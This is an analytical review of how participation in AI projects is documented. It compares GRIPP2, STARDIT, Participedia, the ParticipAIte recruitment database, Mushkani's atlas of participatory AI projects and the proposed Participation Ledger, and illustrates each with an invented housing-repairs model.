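Nunn and colleagues list "code and algorithms" among STARDIT's possible uses. They suggest that a report could state who wrote the code, who reviewed it, its purpose, its licence, its effects and which "projects or forks" it belongs to (a fork is a separate version developed from existing code). Unlike their suggestions for health research and public policy, these leave out the involvement of people affected. They also leave out the people who supply or label training data. The general form has room for both groups,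 but a developer who followed only the suggestions for code would record only the involvement of programmers and reviewers.

The closest STARDIT report to one on an AI project is *Responsible AI use in Evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* (2026), which Nunn wrote. It covers guidance documents on using AI in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, rather than an AI system. It lists four research organisations, a joint working group and a group of outside experts, with a task, a method and a mode of communication for each. The experts were volunteers who commented on drafts. The report omits how many there were, how the organisers found them and what their comments changed, and it lists no patients or other members of the public. Most of those gaps are in optional fields.

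STARDIT's *All public logs* show no new report on an AI system between May and December 2025. Nunn created nearly all of the reports in that period, and most were about health. There is no completed example to judge, so readers can assess whether the form suits AI development only from its fields.

Completed reports can also be weak in the sections where the form itself is well designed. In a report on STARDIT's own Version One, Nunn filled in the impact field with "Accessible and editable by anyone, anywhere", which describes a feature of the website rather than what anyone did differently because it existed.

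### Participedia's format for democratic processes

Participedia is a public website where researchers and practitioners describe cases of public participation in politics and government. Its goal is to find out which democratic innovations work best, for what purposes and under what conditions. Since 2021 it has been widening its coverage to other kinds of participation. *The potential of Participedia as a crowdsourcing tool for comparative analysis* explains that the site is also an experiment in social science, because its contributors supply free data for anyone who wants to compare cases.

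A Participedia entry has three free-text fields: a title, a short description and a narrative. Every other field takes a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. The site machine-translates the text when an entry first appears. According to the site, a contributor can publish an entry with only a title, so an entry can be almost empty despite the detailed format.

The fixed fields are most informative about how a meeting worked. Participedia's *Codebook Case* lists fields for whether participation was open to everyone, how organisers recruited a limited group, and which groups they recruited most heavily. Others cover the background information participants received, whether there were facilitators and how much training they had, and how the group made decisions, including any voting method. These fields would be useful additions to an AI participation record. According to the housing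 record, tenants asked for damp and mould to be treated as urgent, but a reader can't tell whether they voted on it or one persuasive person spoke for everyone.

Participedia's categories for results are much coarser. Contributors choose from five types of change: people's knowledge, civic capacities, the way institutions operate, public policy and the transformation of conflicts. They also answer yes or no to whether there is evidence of impact. Reclassifying damp and mould would count as a "yes", and so would deciding to abandon the model and hire caseworkers. The refusal of an appeals process would appear only if somebody mentioned it in the narrative.

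Contributors also choose the single level of participation that best represents the whole case, on a scale from informing the public to empowering it. They can enter only one level even if, for example, tenants had real power in March and almost none in September. The entry has several fields for funders and organisers but none for what participants received.

### What an AI project would need to add

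The table compares the three formats, using the long form of GRIPP2.

| | GRIPP2 | STARDIT | Participedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write it | The paper's authors | Anyone with a Wikimedia account | Any registered user |
| Recruitment | No separate item | Optional | Fixed options |
| Timing | Stages of the study | Optional stage or dates | Dates of the whole case |
| Influence | Good and bad effects on the research and on people | Outcome compulsory; what changed is optional | Types of change; evidence of impact, yes or no |
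| Participants' pay | No separate item | Optional | No field |
| Reuse of contributed data | No item | Licence, ownership and access for the project's data | No field |
| Later model versions | No item | No field, though a report can name code forks | No field |

Records of when people took part need terms that fit AI development. Nunn and colleagues divide an initiative into planning, doing and evaluating, where evaluating means judging how the whole initiative went. AI developers also use "evaluation" for testing a model, often before release. The tenants who ranked 200 past requests in September took part in evaluation in the developers' sense, while the initiative was still at the "doing" stage. A fixed list of defined lifecycle stages would prevent this confusion. Wikidata could hold the definitions.

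None of the formats links each contribution to permission to reuse it. STARDIT comes closest, but its questions about ownership and licensing apply to the project's data as a whole. The tenants might have agreed that the department could use their rankings to test its own model, while the caseworkers agreed to any public use. A single licence field can't record that difference for another city that wants to train a model on the rankings. An AI record would need to state the permission for each contribution.

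Changes to the model are a bigger problem, because they can make a true record misleading. Suppose the department retrains its model a year later and the new version sorts damp and mould as routine again. A GRIPP2 form in a published paper would still report the tenants' success. So would a STARDIT report or a Participedia entry, until someone noticed and edited it. STARDIT keeps earlier versions of a report, but no field links an entry to the model version it describes. Adding one would at least let readers see that an entry predates the current model.

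STARDIT could already record the project that tenants stopped, but its only choices for an initiative's status are planned, ongoing and completed. The department would have to list the abandoned model as a completed initiative and explain elsewhere what happened. A "stopped" status, with a field for who stopped the work and why, would let researchers find such cases.

STARDIT needs the fewest changes of the three. Nunn and colleagues intended it to incorporate other standards, so an AI version could keep the existing fields, make recruitment, pay and stage compulsory, and add permissions and model versions. GRIPP2's reflections item and Participedia's questions about how groups reach decisions would also improve it. Until someone changes the form, a team can put the extra details in the free-text section at the end of a report, but they would be hard to compare using software.

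## ParticipAIte, a database of how participants were recruited

ParticipAIte is a database that Kim and colleagues built at the University of Michigan to help teams learn from one another. It is almost entirely about recruitment, which is an optional field in STARDIT.

Newcomers mostly have to improvise when recruiting participants. Kim and colleagues found plenty of advice on recruitment in social science, health research and community organising, but no systematic guidance for AI researchers. They also cite interviews in which 70% of AI practitioners reported that their samples were not inclusive.

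### How 37 projects found people

Kim and colleagues gathered their 37 projects from earlier reviews, case studies, recent conference papers and searches on Google Scholar. They deliberately included projects that do not call themselves participatory. Two of the researchers sorted the projects, drawing their categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. They met weekly to agree on the results. The categories cover who took part, who started the recruitment, which routes it used and how much power participants had.

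| Route | Projects | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 22 | Advocacy groups, social services, employers, universities |
| Media and platforms | 17 | Social media, radio, mailing lists, posters, crowdwork sites |
| Personal networks | 10 | Direct contacts, word of mouth, knocking on doors |
| Events | 6 | Conferences, village meetings, training sessions |

The numbers add up to more than 37 because about half of the projects used several routes. Turkopticon, the crowdworkers' tool for rating the people who hire them, used all four. Masakhane used every route except organisations. "Media and platforms" also includes bicycle shops, bus stops and loudspeaker announcements, which teams that usually recruit online might overlook. The appendix lists no route for four projects.

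Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects and participants did in five. Four projects had no clear line between researchers and participants, and for six the papers left it unclear who started the recruitment of at least one group. A few projects fall into more than one of these categories. Where participants started the recruitment, a community had typically asked researchers for help or worked out the research problem with them. This matters because whoever starts the recruitment has usually already decided what the project is about. The housing department, for instance, had chosen to build a model before it emailed anyone.

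The 37 projects most often involved a system's users (24 projects) and the people who created its data (23). Only 14 involved people about whom the system would make decisions, and six involved regulators or others with a role in governance. Fourteen is low for a field that often justifies participation by pointing to the people a system affects. But some projects, such as one that identifies animals in photographs from the Serengeti, have no such people to invite.

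A few papers explained whom their projects had left out. One project built a tool for healthcare workers and left out patients because they were hard to engage and less directly connected to the tool.

The appendix lists 20 projects that did not document recruitment for every stakeholder group, in addition to the 17 that did. Another table there lists only five projects with an undocumented recruitment route for at least one "participant group". Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference, although the larger number may include stakeholders who were not formal participants. Only four projects have no listed route, so most of the 20 papers described recruitment incompletely rather than not at all.

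Nine papers identified their partner organisations or platforms only by type, such as "a nonprofit", and the rest named at least some of them. Kim and colleagues accept that a team may have to withhold names to protect people's privacy, but think the team could still explain why it chose a partner and how the two met.

These counts are a poor guide to how common each method is across the field. Kim and colleagues stopped adding projects when new ones revealed no further categories of recruitment, which is a sensible way to discover the range of methods but doesn't produce a representative sample. Nearly half of the projects were in the United States.

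### The form, field by field

Kim and colleagues turned their categories into a form. They call the person who fills it in the "scribe". The table shows how the housing department might complete the form.

| Field | What the scribe enters | The housing department's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe's role | Their own part in the project | Data scientist |
| Stakeholders | Each group involved, and its role or roles | Tenants: decision subjects and data creators. Caseworkers: decision users |
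| Who initiated | Who started the recruitment of each group | The department, for both groups |
| Mechanism | The route to each group, with details | Tenants: an organisation. Caseworkers: personal networks |
| Lessons | Anything important learned from recruiting the group | Telephone associations that do not answer emails; book an interpreter |
| Call for participation | What the invitation looked like | The notice in the association's newsletter |

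Knowing the scribe's role helps readers judge the rest of the entry. Two of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed described projects in which one part of the team dealt with the community and another built the technology. The technical researchers had little to do with decisions about engaging the community, so if one of them were the scribe, the answers about recruitment might be partly guesswork.

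The scribe can choose from six stakeholder roles: client, collaborator, decision user, data creator, decision subject, and regulator or governor. A group can have more than one. The list is partly meant to remind scribes of people whom the project never treated as formal participants. However, the published description of the form does not define the roles. The tenants' association only passed on an invitation, so one scribe might list it as a collaborator and another might leave it out. Counts of collaborators would then not be comparable across projects.

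For the mechanism, the scribe picks one of four routes and answers a follow-up question or two:

- **an organisation**, such as a charity, university or union: which one, if it is appropriate to disclose that, and how the scribe knew about it;
- **an advertisement**, for example on a mailing list, a crowdwork platform or a train: where it appeared;
- **personal networks**: what the connection was and how the team used it;
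- **an event**, such as a conference or a civic meeting: which one.

The follow-up questions are the most valuable part of the form, especially "How did you know about this organization?" If the answer is that a manager at the housing department used to chair the tenants' association, readers in another city would understand why the association replied so quickly and why their own email might not get the same response.

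The recruitment routes overlap. The department reached its tenants through an association and through a notice in a newsletter, which could count as an advertisement. Cold emails are even harder to classify. The study's appendix lists them under personal networks, although a cold email is by definition sent to a stranger. A scribe who had written to individual tenants without any prior contact would find no obvious option on the form.

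The form also seems to allow only one route per group, which would not suit a project like BigScience, a large collaboration on an open language model. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), BigScience began with 200 to 300 targeted invitations, then issued open ones that attracted around 1,000 people. Entering only "personal networks" or "advertisement" would leave out one of these routes. The scribe should be able to list several routes in order, with the number of people who came through each.

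The form doesn't record participant numbers or characteristics, so readers could mistake the recruitment route for a description of who came. Somebody who hears about a workshop from a disability organisation may be disabled, a carer or a member of its staff. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which covers a series of studies of public space in Montréal, avoided this problem. The researchers recruited through community organisations that served diverse populations, but recorded recruitment sources separately from descriptions of the participants.

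The form also has no separate fields for contributions or benefits, although Kim and colleagues asked their interviewees about both. Nor does it have one for the lifecycle stage, which they recorded for the 37 projects. A ParticipAIte entry for the housing project would explain how the tenants were recruited, but it would not mention damp and mould, the £40 payments or the missing yearly report unless the scribe added them under "lessons". The form would therefore work better as the recruitment part of a fuller record, such as a STARDIT report, than as a participation record by itself.

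### Recording personal networks and funding

Before each interview, Kim and colleagues used published sources to fill in a ParticipAIte entry for one of the interviewee's projects. They then went through the entry with the interviewee, who could supply what was missing. They learned about struggles to find funding, and about the people and institutions whose introductions had made the projects possible. They concluded that recording this "backstage" work would also show universities how much labour it takes.

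Personal networks are the clearest example of what papers leave out. All five interviewees relied on them heavily, but only ten of the 37 projects had documented using them. The interviewees may not be typical, since Kim and colleagues found them through their own contacts. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that many papers omit personal networks, perhaps because an introduction from a friend doesn't sound like a recruitment method.

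A research team can copy how another team built its relationships, though not the relationships themselves. One interviewee said that working with a single organisation had "unlocked" relationships with many local groups. Another had helped to build a network of advocacy and community organisations, with regular events, until groups began to contact the researchers. Kim and colleagues also suggest volunteering with local groups and helping to organise workshops on issues that matter to them. These approaches take longer than sending emails, and a new researcher would benefit from knowing how long.

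Relationships can also disappear when one person leaves. An interviewee in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* explained that Masakhane hired a community manager because it had depended on volunteers who moved on when their jobs or lives changed. With a record of who knew whom, a successor would at least know whom to contact.

Recruiting through personal networks limits who takes part. An interviewee from a nonprofit told Kim and colleagues that organisations in the interviewee's own network would be much more likely to say yes, but that a team that recruits only from its network is "just talking to the same people with the same interests". The interviewee therefore often used cold calls, meaning approaches to strangers by phone, email or direct message. If a participation record includes personal connections, readers can see when a project has recruited only people its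 team already knew.

Cold calls had mixed results. Some got no reply, and others led to short or disappointing collaborations. According to the nonprofit interviewee, an unexpected offer to pay a community group can come across as "weird marketing research". The interviewees advised showing the group some earlier projects, emphasising the payment, and explaining what new contribution the group could make. The nonprofit interviewee had also found it promising to approach directors of advocacy or programming, because an organisation with such a post is more likely to have time to collaborate. Recording tips like these takes little effort and would save other teams much trial and error.

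One interviewee strongly recommended recording how projects found their funding. Interviewees said that projects with community organisations attract less money than defence work, and that little money is available for maintaining systems afterwards. They also said that partner organisations need money for staff and coordination as well as for participants. Funding also affects whether another team can use the same recruitment method. For example, two projects might both report that they "recruited through a nonprofit" when only one had a grant that paid for a coordinator at the nonprofit. The other project would be a better guide for a team with no money.

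### Recording refusals and failed approaches

One interviewee told Kim and colleagues that learning what went wrong in a project is "almost more useful" than learning what went right. Some researchers already publish accounts of what went wrong, and their papers suggest what an entry might contain.

*Promptimizer* (2025), a paper on classifying online content to suit individual users, is unusually frank about recruitment. The researchers contacted the moderators of 17 servers on Discord, a group chat platform, and three let them post a recruitment message. One server banned them for posting without a moderator's approval. Members took them for bots or spammers, even after seeing links to their academic profiles, and some remained suspicious after moderators gave the team a "researcher" badge. Another team could learn from this to ask moderators first and to approach many more communities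 than it needs.

Non-response can change the subject of a study. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), an interview study rather than a participatory project, researchers contacted 18 people from online communities of AI developers, and one replied. They recruited 13 participants through emails within Microsoft and referrals from people there. They then left out the one outsider and limited the study to Microsoft workplaces. If they had reported only the final 13, readers would probably have assumed the study was always meant to be about Microsoft.

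In both cases the most useful information is how many people or groups the researchers approached and how many agreed. It is harder to establish why the others did not. An email might go unanswered because of distrust, a full inbox or a spam filter, and the interviewees said they could not always tell why a cold call had failed. A record should therefore separate "no reply" from "declined", and include a reason only when someone has offered one.

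Kim and colleagues also regard refusal as a form of participation. They suggest that records of refusals could show which communities are missing from participatory AI, and why. They point to informed refusal in bioethics, and want projects to build in ways for people to say no. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes a simple way to do this in BizChat, an AI tool that helps small businesses plan. Entrepreneurs saw a consent screen with the options "Opt in", "Opt out" and "Learn more". Those who opted out could still use the whole tool, but the researchers collected none of their data for the study. A project like this could report how many people wanted the tool but declined to be studied, as distinct from how many never came.

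ParticipAIte's form makes refusals difficult to enter because the scribe lists the groups "involved in the project", which excludes any group that refused. The housing department could mention the second tenants' association under the lessons it learned from recruiting tenants, but software could not find or count it there. The form would match the paper's recommendations much better if it listed every group that a team had approached, with columns for the outcome and any stated reason. It would also need a field for funding.

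### Limits of the evidence, and signs of growth

Kim and colleagues contacted ten researchers they knew had experience of participatory AI, and interviewed five. Four were academics with a background in computer science, and the fifth worked at a nonprofit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their own networks and reputations affected who was chosen and who replied. They do not explain why the other five were not interviewed, and a ParticipAIte entry ought to include this kind of information.

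No community groups were interviewed, so the evidence about why people decline comes entirely from the people who invite them. Those people may be right that some communities distrust universities, but a tenants' association might equally say that the workshop clashed with the school run. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that later studies need to include community groups. They also cite *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024), which focused on community organisations. They summarise it as finding that partnerships often fail to meet these organisations' needs because money is short and the two sides expect different things from AI. A researcher filling in the form alone might not notice either problem, so it would help to let the partner organisation add its own answers.

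A larger interview study, *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024), suggests another difficulty. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 "participation brokers", who bring participants into machine learning projects and turn their work into something developers can use. The brokers found it hard to fit messy information about people's circumstances into the structured data that machine learning requires. A recruitment form has a similar problem on a smaller scale. One of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed said of recruitment that "a lot of it is vibes", which tick boxes don't capture.

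Kim and colleagues populated the database from the published papers in their study, so it also began with the gaps in those papers that it is meant to fill. It will become more informative than the papers only if people who worked on the projects add what they know. The study did not test whether teams recruit better after reading the entries.

Kim and colleagues published their paper in October 2025, and there is little public sign that ParticipAIte has grown since. In June 2026, the publications page of the REALIZE Lab, the Michigan group behind the study, linked to the paper's preprint but not to the database. The lab's home page didn't mention the database either. People may have added entries without any announcement, but ParticipAIte depends on other teams' recruitment stories, and those teams can't contribute unless they know it exists.

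## A public atlas of participatory AI projects

In June 2026, Mushkani presented an atlas of participatory AI projects at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Its curators write each record from public documents, whereas ParticipAIte relies on people who worked on a project to come forward and describe it. Anyone who thinks a record in the atlas is wrong can dispute it.

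The atlas can therefore cover projects whose teams have moved on or would never fill in a form. But curators can use only what somebody chose to publish, so they would miss most of the unanswered emails and personal introductions that Kim and colleagues heard about in interviews. A map of public interest AI from the Humboldt Institute in Berlin instead shows how project teams describe their own work in a survey, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public Interest AI world map* (2023).

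### The earlier review of 95 projects

The atlas builds on a review by Magana Arango and Shilton (2025), *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, which examined 95 projects to work out how participation might affect trust in AI. In 2023 and 2024, they searched Google and YouTube as well as Google Scholar, because many projects never lead to an academic paper. They kept projects that had involved people outside the core research team in designing, developing, evaluating or governing an algorithmic system. They then sorted the projects by region, type of organisation, methods, funding and "theoretical lens", meaning the ideas and motives behind the work.

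Like Kim and colleagues, they wanted variety and stopped searching when further projects added nothing new. The regional patterns they found are therefore a better guide to their collection than to projects worldwide. For example, they found feminist approaches only in Latin American projects, but just six projects in the collection came from that region.

The review's most useful idea is the "shared task", a step of AI development that participants and AI experts do together. In WeBuildAI, which designed a matching algorithm for a service transporting donated food, participants scored how much each factor should count. They later compared several models and chose the one closest to their own views. In another project, emergency workers labelled social media posts about Hurricane Dorian and judged how accurately a model sorted them. Such descriptions are much more informative than the name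 of a method, because a "workshop" could be about choosing a model or choosing a button's colour.

Only 57 of the 95 projects had described their methods in enough detail for Magana Arango and Shilton to match them to stages of development. Some sources also disappeared between the two rounds of searching, including Colombia's AI policy website, which went offline when a new government took over. Magana Arango and Shilton end their review by calling for better ways to report participation, although their own categories don't cover recruitment, pay or other benefits.

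### Which projects qualify

To qualify for the atlas, an AI project needs a documented way for affected people or frontline staff to influence its decisions. This is stricter than the test in the 2025 review, which required clear engagement with people outside the team but didn't require that those people have any influence. The review includes Google's SynthBio, in which crowdworkers edited text drafted by a language model. SynthBio would qualify for the atlas only if those workers could influence a decision about the system. Mushkani does not report how many of the 95 projects failed the stricter test.

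To find more projects, the curators searched for words such as "co-design" and "citizen science" near AI terms. They followed links from civic technology organisations, humanitarian innovation labs and city governments' digital teams. They also looked in places where participation was well established, such as public algorithm registers and community-run data projects.

The curators then checked each candidate's public documents, which had to identify an AI component, a way of participating, a responsible organisation and at least a country. Suitable evidence might be a workshop report for co-design, the rules for contributors for volunteer data collection, or the licence and consent policy for a community dataset. The curators rejected projects that had only statements of good intentions or press releases without practical details, and those that collected data from people who had no influence.

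A press release about the housing department's "close collaboration with tenants" would therefore fail, while the minutes of the meeting that moved damp and mould to "urgent" would probably pass. In borderline cases, however, the curators may infer participation from a register entry that documents oversight or from a community's licensing terms. That seems generous, because a complaints address on a city's register shows only that residents could object, not that anyone did or that the city changed anything as a result.

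The test also makes it hard to include a project that participants stopped. If the tenants had persuaded the department to hire caseworkers instead of building a system, there would be no AI system to develop, deploy or maintain. The atlas labels projects as active, completed, published case, pilot, funded or legacy, and none of these labels means that participants ended the work. The atlas would probably miss some of the strongest examples of participants' influence, as would a collection of model cards.

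### What a record contains

The table groups the main fields that Mushkani lists and shows how a curator might fill them in for the housing project.

| Part of the record | Fields | The housing project |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Project name, lead organisation and its type, partners, location | Repairs model; city housing department; one tenants' association |
| System | Application domain, kind of AI, activity status, start and end years | Housing repairs; a model that sorts requests; active; no end year |
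| Participation | Tier, participants, methods, lifecycle stages | Co-design; tenants and caseworkers; workshops; problem formulation and evaluation |
| Evidence | Main source, corroborating sources, notes | The department's report; the minutes of 9 April |
| Curators' marks | Verification status, evidence grade, review status | Assigned by the curators |

The "tier" is a broad label for the kind of participation, such as community-led, co-design or public consultation. Records describe participants as groups or organisations and hold no personal data. Locations are approximate, so the map does not reveal exactly where a humanitarian or conservation project operates.

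None of the fields listed in the paper covers recruitment, pay or any other benefit. A curator could mention the housing project's newsletter notice, £40 payments and missing yearly report only in the free-text notes, and a researcher could not filter projects by them. The list also has no field for funding, although Magana Arango and Shilton had recorded it and one of Kim and colleagues' interviewees strongly recommended doing so.

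Fields for pay and recruitment would probably be blank for many projects. Mushkani checked the public documents of four urban projects and found payment terms for only one. Blank fields would still be useful, because a researcher could count how many of the 131 projects publish nothing about what participants received.

### The minimum for an interpretable record

Mushkani proposes that a reader can interpret a claim of participation only if the record gives at least the lifecycle stage, the groups or organisations that took part, the decisions they influenced, and the mechanism that turned their input into decisions.

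A record of claimed participation counts as insufficiently documented if it omits the stage, the influence or the mechanism. Meeting this minimum does not certify the quality of the participation. A consultation that changed one trivial setting could meet it, as long as the record included that detail.

The housing department's original paragraph would fail because it mentioned workshops and feedback that "shaped the final system", but no stage or decision. The structured record includes both, but it is weaker on the mechanism, which is whatever carried tenants' views to somebody with the power to change the categories. A workshop only gathers those views, whereas a project board that had to answer every request in writing would count as a mechanism. The invented record cites the minutes of a meeting but doesn't state who made the decision there, so a strict curator might ask for more.

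The curators accept a new record only if it includes the minimum participation fields. Mushkani reports that all 131 existing records have entries for stage, participants and methods, but gives no equivalent figure for decisions influenced, so it is unclear how many have all four. Decisions influenced is the most important of the four fields for judging whether a project is participation-washing.

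### Results from 131 records

The results come from a fixed version of the atlas released in March 2026. More than half of the records, 71, come from four countries: the United States (35), the United Kingdom (16), Canada (13) and Kenya (7). The United States and Canada together account for 48 records, but Mushkani gives North America only 38. Some American and Canadian projects may be counted under global or multi-region work instead.

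The next table shows the stages at which people took part. Many projects appear at more than one stage.

| Lifecycle stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

The figure for problem formulation looks encouraging, because people who take part early have the best chance of changing a project's purpose. By contrast, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the vast majority of 80 initiatives consulted particular communities about narrow implementation details.

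The two findings may be compatible. The atlas is meant to exclude consultation that could not influence any decision, so its selection of projects is more favourable. Also, a record marked "problem formulation" shows when people took part but not how much influence they had. The housing project would qualify for that label because tenants said in March which repairs were urgent, even though the department had already decided to build a model.

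The figure for governance is high partly because Mushkani chose the projects that were not in the 2025 review to broaden the coverage of governance, including algorithm registers. This would also have raised the number of projects in the "participatory governance" tier, which has 22 records. The larger tiers are community-led projects (39) and co-design (26). Only six records are in the public consultation tier, but consultation is probably much more common than that suggests, because the inclusion test excludes consultations without influence.

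The low figures for model training and development are harder to explain by selection alone. Participants may find technical work hard to join, or developers may not think to invite them. WeBuildAI shows that people without technical training can help choose a model if somebody presents the options clearly. The categories may also explain some of the gap, since a volunteer who labels examples is helping with data collection and, arguably, with training.

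Of the 131 projects, 96 began in 2021 or later, and only 29 have an end year. The 79 projects marked as active would not normally have one, but at least 23 of the other 52 also lack one. Some of those are pilots that may still be running.

The "active" label is doubtful in a record built from web pages. Three of the researchers interviewed for ParticipAIte had built tools that nonprofits no longer used. If the website for such a tool stayed online, a curator could easily mark the project as active.

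### Why a filled field is not proof

Mushkani counts a field as complete if it isn't blank, however vague the entry. In the participants field, "Residents" would count just as "14 tenants and 3 repair caseworkers" would. A field that is complete for all 131 records may therefore be uninformative for many of them.

Many of the values are also curators' summaries, not statements taken from a project's documents. Magana Arango and Shilton could match only 57 of their 95 projects to stages of development, yet every record in the atlas has a stage. The curators may have found better documents for the remaining projects or inferred the stage from sparse descriptions. Mushkani does not report how often two curators would agree on a project's stage.

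Every record has a second corroborating source, and 112 have a third. This is reassuring if the sources are independent, but the protocol doesn't require them to be. The housing department could publish a report, a blog post and a conference paper, all saying that tenants had shaped the model. A curator could enter all three, and the claim would still rest on the department's word.

Three marks help readers judge how far to trust a record. The figures are the number of records with each mark.

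| Mark | What it is about | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Verification status | How the curators checked the record | Live 88; indirect 25; mixed 11; from a paper 7 |
| Evidence grade | Strength of the evidence | A 98; B 8; C 25 |
| Review status | How settled the record's place in the atlas is | Core 70; cautious 37; review candidate 24 |

Keeping these marks separate is sensible because a project can have excellent documents and still be a doubtful example of participatory AI. Of the 24 review candidates, seven have an A for evidence and 17 have a B or C. Nine of the 24 are in the tiers for participatory governance or public consultation, where participation in an AI system can be hard to distinguish from general work on AI policy.

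Three quarters of the records are graded A, but the paper does not give the criteria for the grades. An A might mean strong evidence that tenants attended a workshop, or strong evidence that they changed a decision. A researcher who used only grade A records could not be sure which of these very different findings the grade supported. Publishing the criteria would be an easy improvement.

Mushkani rightly advises readers to treat each record as a pointer to other documents and not as an authoritative account. The atlas is a good place to find ten projects that involved people in evaluation, for example, but anyone comparing how much influence those people had would need to read the sources.

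### Gaps in the search

The searches relied mainly on English- and German-language websites. The 2025 review had searched in English and Spanish, but only in English for projects in Africa and Asia. Both searches could easily miss a project documented only in Portuguese or Swahili. The atlas has seven records from Latin America and five from Oceania, but these figures don't show how much participation happens there.

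Besides language, the selection is biased by how easily curators can find a project. A project is easier to find if a law requires its owner to publish details, a funder asks for reports, or it employs someone to run its website. Following links from known organisations also tends to lead to other well-connected ones. Five records rely mainly on Masakhane's website and four on that of Mila, the AI institute in Montréal where Mushkani works. These numbers are small, but they are some evidence that a curator in Nairobi or São Paulo would have found a somewhat different set.

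Mushkani acknowledges these biases and suggests submission forms in several languages, regional curators and payment for communities that review records. When the paper appeared, the atlas had not yet had formal user testing, and Mushkani had not systematically consulted researchers and practitioners in underrepresented regions about which projects were missing.

The sources may also disappear, as Colombia's did. The 131 records rely on 107 web domains, many belonging to small organisations. Each release of the atlas includes an archived copy of its data and schema, so other researchers can check the published counts later. But the release files Mushkani lists don't include copies of the pages the atlas cites, so a reader in ten years might not be able to check a record against its sources.

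### Corrections, annotations and redaction

Each record has three channels for people who object to it or want to add something:

- **A correction or dispute** opens a discussion linked to the record, and may lead the curators to change it.
- **An annotation** adds context, criticism or a missing document beside the record without altering it.
- **A redaction request** asks the curators to remove sensitive information or restrict who can see it.

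Annotations are the most original of the three. Suppose the housing department's record described the project as a success, and the tenants' association added a note that the yearly report had never arrived. The department might later persuade the curators to reword the entry, but the association's note would remain beside it. In STARDIT, both the association and the department could edit the report itself. The atlas protects criticism better but leaves more power with its curators, who review every change. Mushkani's plans include a stewardship group drawn from different kinds of stakeholders, with a policy on conflicts of interest.

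Redaction is harder to reconcile with the atlas's practice of keeping old releases for researchers to cite, because a detail removed today might still be in last year's file. If a record revealed that a particular migrants' group had complained about a government system, removing the group's name from the live version might not protect the group. The paper does not explain how redaction applies to archived releases.

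People can also propose changes to the schema through a separate queue. The tenants' association could use it to ask for a field on benefits delivered, which would fill one of the atlas's largest gaps.

Mushkani gives no figures for how often anyone has used these channels. Participants can dispute a record only if they know it exists, and the protocol has no step for telling them. The curators could write directly to the partner organisations, which the atlas already names for 95 of its projects. This would work better than asking each project's lead organisation to pass on a link, because a lead organisation with an unflattering record would have little reason to do so.

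## An auditable ledger linking contributions to changes in a system

An atlas entry could correctly state that tenants influenced the repairs model without helping a tenant find out whether last month's update undid their work. In February 2026, four months before presenting the atlas, Mushkani proposed a much more demanding record, the Participation Ledger. It would link each contribution to the change that followed, to a test that people can repeat on later versions of the system, and to a right that participants can use if the test fails.

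Mushkani argues that descriptions of participation are too weak without links between contributions and changes to the system. Public bodies and civic projects tend to record workshop comments, labels and complaints informally. Later updates rarely refer back to them, and contributors have no enforceable rights or continuing pay. A project can run excellent workshops, describe them honestly, and drop the results a year later without anyone noticing.

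VoiceTrace, a tool from the MIT Media Lab, links each summary of community input to the comments behind it, so planners can show where a finding came from. If the housing department wrote that tenants worried most about damp, a reader could check which comments supported that. The ledger covers a later step, recording what the department then changed in the model.

### Seven kinds of entry

The table lists the ledger's entry types, with examples of what the housing department might enter if it adopted the scheme.

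| Entry | What it records | Housing project |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Something a participant supplied | Tenants ask the department to treat damp and mould as urgent |
| Change | A modification to the system, and the contributions behind it | The department moves damp and mould to "urgent" |
| Artefact | One version of a model, dataset, set of prompts or policy | Repairs model, version 2 |
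| Test | A repeatable check of the participants' concern | The model must mark 20 past requests about damp as urgent |
| Evaluation run | The result of one test on one version | Version 2 passes |
| Voucher | A steward's authority to pause or restrict a function | The tenants' association may pause automatic sorting if the test fails |
| Credit | Recognition for a contribution that is still useful | The association earns a credit when the test catches a fault |

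Developers who record a change have to cite the contributions that prompted it, identify what they modified and attach at least one test. Whoever runs a test has to record the exact version they tested. Together the entries form a graph, a network of items with labelled links, which software can search in either direction. A tenant could start from the request about damp and find the latest test result, while an auditor could start from a failed test and find out who had raised the problem. The ledger takes its basic vocabulary from PROV, a web standard for describing provenance, so that software in different organisations could read the same file.

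Recording the model version would fix a weakness of GRIPP2, STARDIT and Participedia, whose entries can become misleading when a model changes. If the department retrained its model and version 3 treated damp as routine again, the ledger would show a failed evaluation run for that version. If nobody had tested version 3, the ledger would show that no evaluation had been recorded.

The ledger is less suited to requests that don't lead to changes. The tenants' request for an appeals process would appear as a contribution with no linked change, and a reader couldn't tell whether the department had refused it, forgotten it or not reached it yet. Mushkani mentions recording decisions about complaints, but none of the seven entry types is for a refusal. Adding one, with a date and a reason, would be simple.

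Individual contributions are harder to link to changes in a system when the dataset is large. For LIVS, a collection of judgements about images of public spaces, 18 people in Montréal compared more than 40,000 pairs of images, according to *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani's doctoral thesis. The team used 35,510 of the comparisons to adjust an image model. Hardly any single comparison would have made a noticeable difference, and the training method lost some of the information in neutral and mixed judgements because it needed a clear preference for each pair. A ledger could accurately link the whole batch to the new version of the model, but that link would not show which judgements had little effect.

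### What each contribution has to record

Under the ledger's Participation Evidence Standard, an auditor can treat a contribution entry as complete only if it identifies the kind of contribution, its date and context, and the contributor's role. The entry must also state what the contributor consented to, how long the organisation may keep the material, the payment terms and the permitted uses. For example, a community group might let developers test a model with its prompts but not train on them, or allow training only for a non-commercial model.

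STARDIT lacks separate permissions like these, which would show another city which of the housing project's rankings it could use for training.

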